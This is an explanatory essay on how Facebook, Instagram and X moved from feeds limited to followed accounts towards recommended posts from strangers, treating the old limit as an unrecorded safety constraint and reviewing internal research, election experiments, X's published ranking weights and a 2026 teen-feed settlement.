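# The Social-Graph Filter and the Loss of Unstated Safety Constraints

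## What a feed filter is and what counts as an unstated constraint

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that users see when they open a service such as Facebook, Instagram or X (Twitter until 2023). In the early years, feeds held almost only posts from the friends, pages and groups a user had chosen. Over the past decade, the large services have added posts from strangers, which software picks by predicting what each user will watch, like or answer. The old limit was a product design choice that nobody presented as a safety measure, but it may have kept out some harm. If it did, the engineers who removed it to improve the feed had no document describing that effect. A protection can be lost in the same way in any system that people tune towards a measured result, including game-playing programs and chatbots.

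### Collecting, then ranking

Feed software first collects a candidate set, the posts it may show a given user at a given moment. A ranker, a model that scores each candidate, then decides their order. *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018) describes both steps for Facebook, whose News Feed Mosseri then ran. The available stories came from friends, followed Pages and joined groups, and Facebook ranked them by a relevancy score built on predictions, such as how likely the user was to comment. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, compares the feeds of five platforms and describes a further stage after ranking, in which the platform inserts advertisements and breaks up runs of posts by one author.

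The social-graph filter acts on the collecting step. The social graph, or follow graph, is the network of who follows or is friends with whom on a platform. The filter is the rule that a feed may show only posts written or reshared by accounts the user has chosen. If F(u) is the set of accounts that user u has chosen, the candidate set C(u) is every post that a member of F(u) wrote or reshared, and the feed is C(u) sorted by a score s(u, p) for each post p. The ranker never scores a stranger's post that no one in F(u) reshared, even if that post would have had the highest score of the day. If a large slice of all public posts replaced C(u), the same ranker could produce a very different feed.

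Two pages from Meta, Facebook's parent company, show the swap. In *Facebook Feed AI system*, the "gather inventory" step collects posts from friends, followed Pages and joined groups. In *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the step with the same label collects a portion of the public content on Facebook. Some feeds merge the two supplies. X (2026) describes one that uses a single model to rank both posts from accounts the user follows and posts from accounts the user does not follow, called out-of-network posts.

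Reshares and likes make the filter's boundary a little unclear. In the 2000s, neither Facebook nor Twitter let users reshare posts, according to an essay on recommendation algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Once they did, strangers' posts could reach a user's feed, but only if an account the user had chosen to follow passed them on. Likes are harder to classify. Twitter began to show users posts that the people they followed had only liked. In *And You Will Know Us by the Company We Keep*, the technology writer Eugene Wei recalls finding this so confusing that he lost track of whom he followed. Someone who likes a post has not chosen to pass it on, so these posts fall outside the filter as defined above.

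The ranker still mattered when a feed had a filter. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Most people therefore didn't see a post that the ranker put near the bottom.

### What the ranker aims at

A platform wants advertising revenue and users who are happy enough to return. Neither goal helps software that must pick one post for one person now, because nobody can measure how that single choice affects revenue a year later. The ranker therefore works towards a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. The usual proxy is engagement, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. In a typical scheme

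s(u, p) = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(comment) + w₃·P(reshare) + …

where each P is the predicted probability that user u will take that action on post p, and the company sets the weights w. A user who comments because a post delighted her and a user who comments because it made her furious add the same amount.

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, has more general terms for this arrangement. A system observes its situation, called the state, and chooses an action according to a rule called its policy. It then receives a reward, a number that the designers define. Over many trials, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with high reward more likely. The target is usually the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later ones count for less. The reward is also a proxy, and training raises it whether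 or not it reflects what the designers wanted. Many feed rankers instead learn to predict clicks or comments from records of past behaviour. In both cases, the system's behaviour depends on the number to be raised and the actions available for raising it. A team that watches only the number can widen the available actions without much thought.

### Protection that nobody wrote down

The privacy law paper *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) observes that society restrains conduct by law, markets and social norms, and also by "structure", the physical and technical barriers that make some acts harder. A fence is an explicit structural constraint, since someone put it up to keep people out. A latent structural constraint protects people by accident, as a side effect of the state of technology.

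One of the essay's examples is the paper court file. These files were public and often contained social security numbers and financial details. But anyone looking for such details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through what might be thousands of pages. That labour was enough to prevent widespread searching, so legislators had no need to forbid it. Putting searchable records on public websites removed both the labour and the protection it provided.

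Surden gives two reasons why such losses take people by surprise. First, while something keeps unwanted conduct rare, the issue attracts little attention, and policymakers may neither know nor care which mechanism is responsible. (The lack of a law is therefore poor evidence that anyone decided to leave people unprotected.) Second, structural barriers tend to be all or nothing. A driver can break a speed limit by a little and pay a small fine, whereas a technical barrier stops nearly everyone until it becomes easy to get past, and then it stops nobody.

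Paper court files are a good but inexact parallel for feeds. They were hard to search because of the technology of the time, whereas the social-graph filter was a rule that companies chose. Any protection it gave was still a by-product, and Surden's notion of structure can include by-products of design. A more useful difference is that outside technology removed the courts' paper barrier, while a platform removes its own filter and can examine it beforehand.

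An unstated constraint, in the sense that matters for feeds and for trained systems generally, has to pass three tests:

- It limits what the system can do.
- The limit prevents some harm.
- No objective, rule or test records it as protection.

The paper archive passes all of them. The social-graph filter's limit is clear from its design. Only a comparison of feeds with and without the filter can show whether it prevented harm, so for now it is a candidate for an unstated safety constraint.

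Whether the constraint was on record depends on the date. Facebook published its rules for recommended posts in August 2020. In *Recommendation Guidelines*, Rosen (2020) explained that recommended content needs certain standards because it "doesn't come from accounts you choose to follow". Meta's undated rules page, *Reducing the distribution of problematic content*, repeats this reasoning. By August 2020 at the latest, then, the company had acknowledged in writing that users' choice of sources had provided some protection. It did so to justify new rules for recommendations, and did not suggest keeping the old limit.

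Two other kinds of failure look similar but need different remedies. One is the removal of a safety feature by people who know what it is for. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter prompted users to add a comment when they shared a post. Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reported that retweets and quote tweets together fell by 20%, and credited the change with slowing misleading information. The company still dropped the prompt that December, after finding that 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word. That decision is debatable, but Twitter made it with the protection on record.

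The other is a stated goal with a bad measure. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. YouTube then switched to watch time. The system hadn't lost a limit; the company was measuring the wrong thing, and the fix was to change the measure. A bad measure and a lost limit can compound each other, because a limit on the available posts also limits how far a ranker can go wrong when it uses a bad measure.

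Friction that engineers add on purpose also fails the test about records. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects examples of systems that waste time or computing power for the sake of some human value. The stock exchange IEX, for example, sends every order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, adding a delay of 350 microseconds to blunt the advantage of high-frequency traders. In the paper's terms, the cable is a poor solution to the basic problem of passing orders between traders because it also addresses an enhanced problem, fair trading, which takes human judgement to define. Ohm and Frankle continue Surden's proposal by suggesting that where technology has worn away an accidental barrier, a regulator could require a deliberate delay in its place and adjust its length.

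Ohm and Frankle also note that good programmers learn from their first courses to remove inefficient code. IEX's engineers leave the cable alone because they know about the enhanced problem. No one protects an accidental barrier in this way, so a competent engineer who sees only the basic problem will consider it waste and remove it.

### Four things the filter may have done

Surden suggests asking what a new technology makes easier, which unwanted behaviour the earlier difficulty had limited, and what else could limit it without restricting good uses. Feeds make it easier to find, among millions of strangers' posts, the few that a particular user would stop for. Wei describes the follow graph as a rough substitute for knowing a person's interests. Software that learns those interests directly from behaviour no longer needs the substitute.

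It is much less certain which harms the social-graph filter prevented. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper says that many of the critics' safety concerns relate to content from outside a user's connections, but its authors knew of no rigorous research on the safety of feed algorithms or their major features. The four protections below are therefore hypotheses.

**The user chose the source.** Someone who follows an account has some idea what it posts and can unfollow it. Rosen acknowledged this protection, but it was probably weaker than it sounds because apps steer the choice. Wei describes lists of suggested accounts and sign-up screens that push people to import their contact books. Wei also says people seldom unfollow anyone because doing so is awkward. Many users also deliberately follow accounts that do them no good.

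**Wide reach needed many people to pass a post on.** Under the filter, a post travelled beyond its author's followers only if some of them reshared it, then some of their followers did, and so on, and each person could decline. Small changes in willingness to reshare can greatly affect reach. In a toy simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, cutting the chance that users see a post by 10% barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. A recommender can show a post to a large audience without anyone choosing to pass it on. But resharing takes only one tap, and people readily pass on false and spiteful posts.

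Twitter ran something close to a trial of these first two ideas. In the weeks around the 2020 election, it stopped recommending posts from accounts a user didn't follow when the reason for the recommendation was that someone the user followed had liked the post or followed its author. Engadget's *Twitter will limit retweets to combat election misinformation* quotes the company as calling the slower spread "a worthwhile sacrifice". Twitter found no statistically significant difference in the prevalence of misinformation and no meaningful drop in abuse reports. It restored the recommendations about a week after the vote, saying that the pause had kept many people from discovering new conversations and accounts. This is weak evidence against the hypotheses, because the pause was short, closed only one route among several, and coincided with other election measures, and Twitter's update gives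 no effect sizes. The complaint about lost discoveries fits Surden's warning that structural constraints block good conduct along with bad, which is why he would replace a lost constraint with something narrower.

**The ranker had few posts to choose from.** Suppose a user follows 200 accounts that each post twice a day. The ranker has 400 new posts a day, most of them mundane, and the most inflammatory of them may be fairly mild, unlike the most inflammatory of ten million. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper compares content from accounts the user chose to a bicycle crank, limited by the rider's own effort, and content from unconnected accounts to a petrol engine. If this protection was real, it varied from person to person. Someone who followed 5,000 busy accounts had little of it even when the filter was intact.

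**Authors faced people who knew them.** Wei observes that what people are willing to post depends on who they think will see it: "Our followers are our implied audience." Someone who posts a cruel or invented story faces consequences when colleagues and relatives read it. A feed that ignores the follow graph picks a different audience for each post, and the author may never encounter any of those readers again. The argument applies much better to Facebook, where friendship is mutual, than to Twitter, where anyone could follow anyone and many accounts had no real name attached. Even on Facebook, many users grew reluctant to post anything once their parents and employers had joined.

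## Facebook: from friends' posts to recommended posts

Facebook launched News Feed in September 2006. Until then, users had to visit their friends' profile pages one by one to see what they were doing. News Feed gathered friends' new photos, status updates and break-ups into a single list. Hundreds of thousands of users joined protest groups, and Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, replied that nobody's privacy settings had changed. He was right, but the launch had removed the effort of checking each profile, a latent structural constraint of the kind Surden described a year later. News Feed had the social-graph filter from the first day, since its stories came from the user's own friends.

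Early ranking leaned on the graph too. In 2010 Facebook's engineers described a formula called EdgeRank, which scored a story by adding up the interactions ("edges") attached to it, such as comments and tags:

score = Σ uₑ · wₑ · dₑ

Here uₑ is the viewer's affinity with the edge's creator, wₑ is a weight for that type of edge, and dₑ shrinks as the edge ages. Affinity came from earlier interactions between the two accounts, so a stranger's post would have scored close to zero even without the filter. Facebook needed a ranker that could predict interest from something other than affinity before it could usefully show strangers' posts in the feed.

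### From 1,500 posts to trillions

Lars Backstrom, who managed the engineers working on the ranking, wrote in *News Feed FYI* (2013) that users had an average of 1,500 potential stories from friends, followed people and Pages each time they visited, and that most did not have time to read them all. Brian Boland, an advertising executive at the company, wrote in 2014 that the feed showed about 300 of these, and that people who had many friends and had liked many Pages could have as many as 15,000.

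In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts from friends and family over posts from Pages. The company then gradually introduced recommendations from accounts outside users' social graphs. In August 2020 Instagram, which Facebook had bought in 2012, began showing suggested posts to users who had seen all the new posts from accounts they followed. A year later it was testing suggestions placed among those posts. The company also added Reels, short videos recommended by software, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021.

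The general plan dates from 2022. In an April memo that The Verge later published, Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, told employees to turn the feed into a "discovery engine". Zuckerberg used the same phrase with investors that month. In July he told them that about 15% of the posts in a person's Facebook feed came from accounts the person didn't follow, and he expected that share to more than double by the end of 2023.

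Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), a quarterly account of what Americans see in Facebook's feed, now refers to "trillions of eligible posts". This figure is not comparable with Backstrom's 1,500, which counted the posts one person could see on one visit. The trillions appear to be the whole stock of posts, which simpler software has to narrow to a shortlist before the ranker scores any of them. Facebook once did this by selecting posts from a user's friends and the accounts she followed, and it now does much of it by predicting her interests.

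### Why the company opened the feed

Competition was the reason executives gave most openly. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, fills its main feed with videos it predicts the viewer will find interesting, regardless of who made them. In his memo, Alison described the danger as failing to evolve in response. Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, had already told users in 2021 that the app faced serious competition from TikTok and YouTube and would show them more from accounts they did not follow.

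The fullest account of the causes comes from an antitrust case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, sued Facebook in 2020 for monopolising what it called personal social networking. It lost in November 2025. The ruling of the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) attributes the change in the feeds to six developments:

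- Smartphone ownership among Americans rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and people began keeping up with friends in group chats.
- Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video.
- AI became able to search an enormous stock of posts for the ones a given person would enjoy.
- Friend lists went out of date. One executive's email from 2022 called many people's friend graphs "stale".
- TikTok put all this together and took users' time.
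- Posting in public went out of fashion.

By the time Meta opened the feed, the pool of posts eligible under the old rule was shrinking, which complicates the explanation that engineers removed a working limit just to raise a metric. An internal Instagram document described "running out" of posts from friends and family to show, and a Facebook presentation called it "almost impossible" to increase the number of friends' posts in the feed. Keeping the filter would therefore not have preserved the feed of 2013. Facebook would have had fewer posts to show, with more of them from Pages and groups.

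This history calls for some caution because Meta had strong reason to stress how little friends' posts now matter. Its defence depended on showing that its apps had become entertainment services that compete with TikTok, and its executives wrote several of the documents after the FTC had sued. Cause and effect are also unclear, since the court found that the other five developments changed people's posting habits and that this change reinforced those developments. People may well have posted less for their friends because the feed had filled with professional video.

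Meta could measure the benefits of discovery. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2023 that better recommendations had raised time spent by 7% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram that year. Removing all advertisements has a similar effect on Facebook. The court recorded that a small group of users who see no advertisements, as part of an experiment, spend 7% more time on the service.

It is harder to tell whether users gained as much. In July 2022 so many Instagram users complained about strangers' videos that Mosseri temporarily reduced the number of recommendations. The FTC argued in court that Meta's neglect of friends' and family's content was a sign of declining quality. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, the judge was not persuaded and found that Meta's products had continuously improved.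 The finding concerned product quality under competition law, so the court did not need to decide whether recommended posts were safe.

### How much friends still supply

Meta published its first report on widely viewed content in August 2021. Stepanov, a director of product management at the company, wrote in *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* that 57% of the posts people saw came from family and friends. He attributed this to earlier efforts to give friends and family more of the feed. The equivalent figures for the first half of 2026 are about a third of that.

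| Source of Feed views in the US | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| Groups the viewer had joined | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Accounts followed publicly, such as Pages | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| Unconnected posts | 39.0% | 36.6% |
| Other (events, logging discrepancies) | 12.8% | 13.8% |

Unconnected posts are now the largest single source, and they outnumber friends' and groups' posts together in both quarters. Yet Meta still introduces the figures by describing posts from friends or joined groups as "by far, the most common experience in Feed". The mix shifted slightly back towards friends' posts between the two quarters, but two quarters are too few to show a trend.

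Meta warns that its definitions change and that "historical comparisons may be imperfect", so the 2021 and 2026 figures should be compared with caution. The categories overlap, because a friend can post in a group, so Meta has to assign each view to one of them. Under the current rule, given in the companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a view goes into the first category that fits, starting with recommended content, then friends, publicly followed accounts and groups. The guide says this order runs from the most common category to the least. Friends were the most common source in 2021, so if Meta ordered the categories the same way then, it would have counted views that fit both categories under friends, whereas it now counts them under recommendations. This is an inference about the old rule, but such a change would exaggerate the fall in friends' share of views.

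Even so, reclassification probably doesn't account for the whole change. If every view counted under "groups" and "other" in the first quarter of 2026 really belonged to friends, their share would still be only 46.3%. For mislabelling in the unconnected category alone to explain the drop from 57%, Meta would have to have mislabelled nearly all of that category. The share of friends' posts has surely fallen a long way, although nobody outside the company can say that it fell by exactly 38 points.

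Views are also an imperfect measure of what people take in. Meta counts a view when a post covers at least half the screen for a quarter of a second, so a cousin's photo that someone scrolls past counts the same as a stranger's video that they watch twice. The reports leave out everything people watch outside the main feed, including on the Reels tab.

Figures for time spent avoid both difficulties, and they are lower. Content from friends accounted for 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram, according to internal data from January 2025 cited by the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The Facebook share had fallen by almost a quarter in two years, which implies it was about 22% in early 2023, and the Instagram share had fallen by more than a third. Over the same period, the share of time spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook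 and more than tripled on Instagram.

Some of the remaining 83% and 93% comes from accounts the viewer follows, such as a newspaper or a singer. Meta calls a post "connected" if the viewer has friended or followed its author, so these posts also pass the social-graph filter. Reels, however, are entirely unconnected and take up most of the time Americans spend on Instagram, so the filter now applies to only a minority of what people watch there.

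The court also reported that friends' original posts make up less than 15% of the posts users see in their Facebook feeds. Another internal document gave a figure of 25%, possibly because it included posts that friends had reshared. If so, around two in five posts that arrive through friends are reshares of other people's posts. The filter always let reshared posts through, and they matter a good deal to the evidence on harm.

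### What Facebook's researchers found about groups and reshares

Facebook's best-known internal finding about recommendation comes from a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company. Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman (2020) described it in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. Lee had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. She wrote that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" and attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to Facebook's recommendation tools, chiefly the features that suggested groups to join.

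The 64% figure is striking but hard to interpret without a comparison. If the same tools also produced about 64% of joins to gardening groups, they were simply how people found groups and did not particularly favour extremist ones. The figure also doesn't show how many of those people would have found the groups by searching. In a later internal test, in 2019, a Facebook researcher created an account for an invented conservative mother in North Carolina. NBC News reported in 2021 that within two days Facebook was suggesting groups devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory. The test gives evidence of what kinds of groups the tools recommended, but not of how the recommendations affected real users.

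These findings are about recommendation, but they do not show what happens when a feed drops the social-graph filter, because a user who joins a suggested group adds it to her graph. The group's posts then reach her feed as connected content, and the filter allows all of them. Facebook stopped recommending political groups in the US before the 2020 election and made the policy permanent in January 2021. That policy is consistent with the earlier doubt about how freely users choose sources that an app has suggested.

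Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that the 2018 ranking gave one point for a like, five for a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment or reshare. In internal research on sharing among friends, Facebook's data scientists later warned that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

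One part of the ranker gave extra weight to posts predicted to spread through long chains of reshares. A reader at the end of such a chain knows the person who shared the post but may know nothing about its author. In April 2020 Stepanov, who announced the first report on widely viewed content a year later, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook remove the extra weight. In early tests on posts about politics and health, removing it had reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects. According to Stepanov's notes, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to all posts if it would materially reduce interactions.

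The company's tests are better evidence that resharing caused harm than the high rate of falsehood among reshared posts, because false content fell when the company changed the ranker. The high rate may simply reflect people choosing to reshare sensational things. All of this happened while friends, groups and Pages supplied most of the feed, so the social-graph filter was largely intact, yet a ranker with a bad proxy objective still promoted many harmful posts that had passed through it. This seems to weaken the hypothesis that wide reach was safer when many people had to pass a post on, at least where the ranker rewards resharing.

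### The 2020 election experiments

Meta and a group of academics ran much larger trials around the 2020 US presidential election. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, recruited about 23,000 consenting adults on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. From late September to late December, a randomly chosen part of each sample saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked feed. The researchers tracked what appeared on people's screens and surveyed their political views.

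People with the chronological feed used the apps much less. On Facebook, participants with the normal feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent only 37% more. The chronological feed also showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, but uncivil posts became rarer, and posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences became more common.

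After three months, Guess and colleagues found that none of this had a significant effect on how far apart people stood on issues, how much they disliked the other party or how much they knew about politics. The samples were large enough to detect quite small average effects. Still, three months at the end of a bitter campaign may be the wrong time to look, because most voters had settled views and also heard about politics elsewhere. A later experiment on X suggests that switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects, which could also explain the null result.

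The experiment compared two ways of ordering roughly the same posts. In 2020, both versions of the Facebook feed drew overwhelmingly on accounts and groups the user had chosen. Even in mid-2022, by Zuckerberg's figure, only about 15% of the feed came from elsewhere. The null result is therefore not proof that adding strangers' posts was harmless, although it is sometimes cited that way in arguments about "the algorithm".

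The rise in untrustworthy content shows that the filter does not protect users from unreliable sources they have chosen themselves. Their own friends, groups and Pages were supplying that content, and Facebook's ranker had been pushing it down. With the ranker removed and the filter still in place, more of it reached users' screens.

The size of that rise may not hold in ordinary times. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024), replying to the study in *Science*, pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, several of which changed the ranked feed. They estimated that views of misinformation fell by about a quarter as a result. The study was therefore comparing the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less misinformation than usual. The criticism is fair, though it affects the findings on exposure more than those on attitudes.

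In a companion experiment, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users for three months. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about current events. The researchers again found no significant effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

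This trial made the social-graph filter stricter than it had been since resharing began, because friends could supply only their own posts. The result supports Facebook's internal warnings about what reshares carry, but removing reshares also removed accurate news. Neither trial was designed to measure the harms that parents and state governments complain of, such as compulsive use or contact with predators.

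Meta has come closer to testing the filter itself on Instagram, but it has not published the results. Mosseri said in 2024 that the company had run several tests that made a feed of followed accounts the default for some users. He said a minority were happy with it and many forgot they had it, but over time the group as a whole used Instagram less and reported being less satisfied. Their friends received fewer likes, comments and messages, and began to use the app less too.

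The fall in use is weak evidence for recommendations, because people who think the app is too absorbing would count it as a success. The fall in satisfaction is better evidence and deserves some weight, even though the company reporting it has an interest in the answer. But Mosseri gave no sample sizes, test lengths or effect sizes. He also didn't report what the users saw, so we can't tell whether the older kind of feed exposed them to less harm.

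### A followed-accounts feed for American teenagers

In November 2025, Meta was challenging in court a California law that restricted personalised feeds for teenagers. In its complaint, Meta (2025) argued that the restrictions were unconstitutional because a feed is a compilation of other people's speech, which the First Amendment protects. Nine months later, it agreed to let teenagers opt out of the personalised feed.

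The agreement settled a lawsuit in which state attorneys general accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years. The states announced up to $17 billion. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) arrives at about $18 billion by including a separate agreement with Texas. Florida and New Mexico also did not join the multistate settlement.

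One of the many terms of Meta's settlement gave the company four months to offer users under 18 the option of a "non-personalized feed". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that opposes the settlement, reports that the term defines this feed as posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order. This feed applies the social-graph filter without using a ranker. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the option among measures to protect teenagers' mental health, so a limit that began as a product design is now documented as a safety measure for these users.

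Instagram began introducing the option in December 2026. According to its help page, as summarised in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026), the Home and Reels feeds will contain only posts from accounts the teenager follows, newest first. Anyone can still use the recommended "For you" feed, including teenagers whose parents have made the followed-accounts feed the default.

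It is not entirely clear who can set that default. In August Meta said that teenagers would be able to choose a non-algorithmic feed "as their default". Engadget's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026) first described the December change as a simple opt-out, but was corrected that evening to say that only a parent or guardian can change the default. Ammon News' *US teens, and only teens, can have a 'Following' feed* reprints the corrected version. If the correction is right, a teenager acting alone can visit the followed-accounts feed, but the app will still open to the recommended one each time.

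A parent who wants to change this must first link accounts through Meta's supervision tools. EFF points out that this reduces the teenager's privacy, because the parent then receives the usernames of the teenager's connections and of everyone who messages her. EFF thinks a chronological feed is a useful control and would offer it to users of all ages, but adults don't get it by default.

The option's effect will probably depend on the default setting. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Fortune (2026) that he was disappointed the settlement did not turn recommendations off by default. Evidence at the trial supports his worry, since very few teenagers used Instagram's "take a break" reminders while these were optional. Meta later switched them on for all teenage accounts.

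Any effect on safety will also be hard to isolate. Teenagers will use the followed-accounts feed only if they or their parents want it, and the same settlement gives them a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 am and hidden like counts. To measure the filter's own effect, Meta would have to assign the feed at random and keep the other protections the same in both groups.

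## X: from followed accounts to a learned recommender

Outsiders know more about X's feed than about Facebook's. The company has published much of the code, and its app offers two feeds, so researchers can assign people to one or the other without the company's help. In 2023 the "Following" tab held posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The "For you" tab, the default, added posts from other accounts and reordered everything. Switching from Following to For you therefore removed the social-graph filter and added a ranker at the same time.

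### What Twitter published in 2023

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and released part of its recommendation code the following March. Fortune (2023) described two main steps. A program called Home Mixer gathered tweets from several sources, and a machine-learning model then scored and sorted them. In a blog post published with the code, Twitter's engineers wrote that each request drew about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of tweets, and that on average half of these candidates came from accounts the user did not follow.

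The follow graph still limited the out-of-network half. Under a rule the engineers called "social proof", Home Mixer dropped an out-of-network tweet unless someone the user followed had engaged with it or followed its author. Someone who follows 200 accounts, each of which follows 500 others, could receive tweets from up to 100,000 further authors under this rule, which is still a small part of Twitter. By 2023 the engineers had described the rule in writing as a quality safeguard, so the company recognized that even a second-hand connection gave the user some protection. Twitter had switched off this kind of recommendation around the 2020 election.

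The 2023 release showed roughly what the ranker optimized for. New York University's CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, reported that the formula valued a like at half a retweet, a reply at 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered at 75. A commentary from the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the formula also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a user choosing "not interested in this tweet". But Twitter left out key parameters, the trained models and the data, so nobody could rerun the system to see what it would show.

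### The 2026 pipeline

Musk promised a fuller release in January 2026, to be repeated every four weeks with notes on what had changed. The first came on 20 January (PPC Land, 2026). Developers who examined it found that X had hidden the weights (VentureBeat, 2026). Major updates followed in May and August, and the August one added the model configuration and the filters, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

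The published system collects candidates in two separate ways. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. A second component, Phoenix, searches a worldwide stock of posts for the rest. It turns the user's features and past engagement into a list of numbers u, and each post into a list v of the same length. It then ranks posts by the dot product

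u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

and keeps those with the highest values. Training arranges the numbers so that a high product indicates a post this user is likely to engage with. A post can score well here even if the user has no connection to its author.

The single model that scores both supplies is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, which X adapted from the Grok-1 language model. For each post, the transformer predicts the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. It scores every candidate without reference to the others, so a post's predictions don't depend on which posts happen to compete with it. The basic score is again a weighted sum of predicted actions. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the August release, lists the weights, including these:

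| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send privately | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, and the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post, a 0.5% chance of replying and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the post's score, the reply adds another 0.025, and the report subtracts about 0.012. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct them.

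X's ranker gives weight to following the author, which rewards showing a stranger's post that persuades the user to follow the stranger. The stranger's posts then become in-network posts.

### Which rules survived

X states in the notes to the May release that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that an engineer designs for a model, such as a count of how often the reader has liked this author's posts. X's transformer instead learns from the record of what the reader liked, replied to and shared. The claim appears fair for the model's predictions, but the final order also depends on many hand-written rules.

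The most relevant of these rules lowers the scores of out-of-network posts. Documentation on Mintlify, a site that hosts software manuals, quotes a line from the early 2026 code that multiplies such a post's score by a constant. X withheld the constant's value, 0.75, until August.

With this discount, the follow graph lowers the scores of strangers' posts instead of excluding them. Let m be the number that multiplies a stranger's score. Setting m = 0 puts every stranger at the bottom, much as the social-graph filter kept them out, and m = 1 treats strangers and followed accounts alike. At m = 0.75, a stranger's post outranks a followed account's original post whenever its score before the discount is more than a third higher. The best of several hundred million posts can probably clear that margin easily. Surden's court files lost their protection once they became easy to search, whereas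 the protection from a 25% discount weakens gradually as the search for strangers' posts improves, even though the constant in the code stays the same.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, reports that the same 0.75 applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows, so only those accounts' original posts are exempt. The rule therefore weakens one route by which strangers' posts always entered the old feed. The blogger also reports an optional multiplier of 0.00001 for brand-new users, off by default, which would in practice restore the filter until the system had more data on them.

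Other rules also depend on who follows whom. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. Some rules don't use the graph. An author's second post in a batch keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts never keep less than 25%. One post from a little-known author can also be moved up to around fifteenth place.

X seems to have dropped the 2023 social-proof rule. Its May notes list twelve filters, and none requires a link between the reader and an author they don't follow. AuthorSocialgraphFilter only removes accounts that the reader has blocked or muted. The list doesn't explain the rule's absence, and the function may survive elsewhere in the system. If X did drop the rule, this loss would differ in kind from that of the original filter, because the engineers had already described the social-proof rule as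 a safeguard.

X does have explicit protections that apply only to posts from strangers. After ranking, a separate program checks each post for labels such as spam, malicious links and sexual content. A post is exempt from 26 of these checks if the reader follows its author, according to JOPR. One reason is that a strict spam detector also catches many innocent posts, and a reader loses more when it hides a post from someone she chose to follow than when it hides one from a stranger. X's engineers therefore treat a follow as evidence that a post is welcome, and they have written replacement rules for when that evidence is missing, as Facebook did in 2020. The rules only cover harms that someone has thought to label, which leaves out a mild exaggeration that reaches ten million people.

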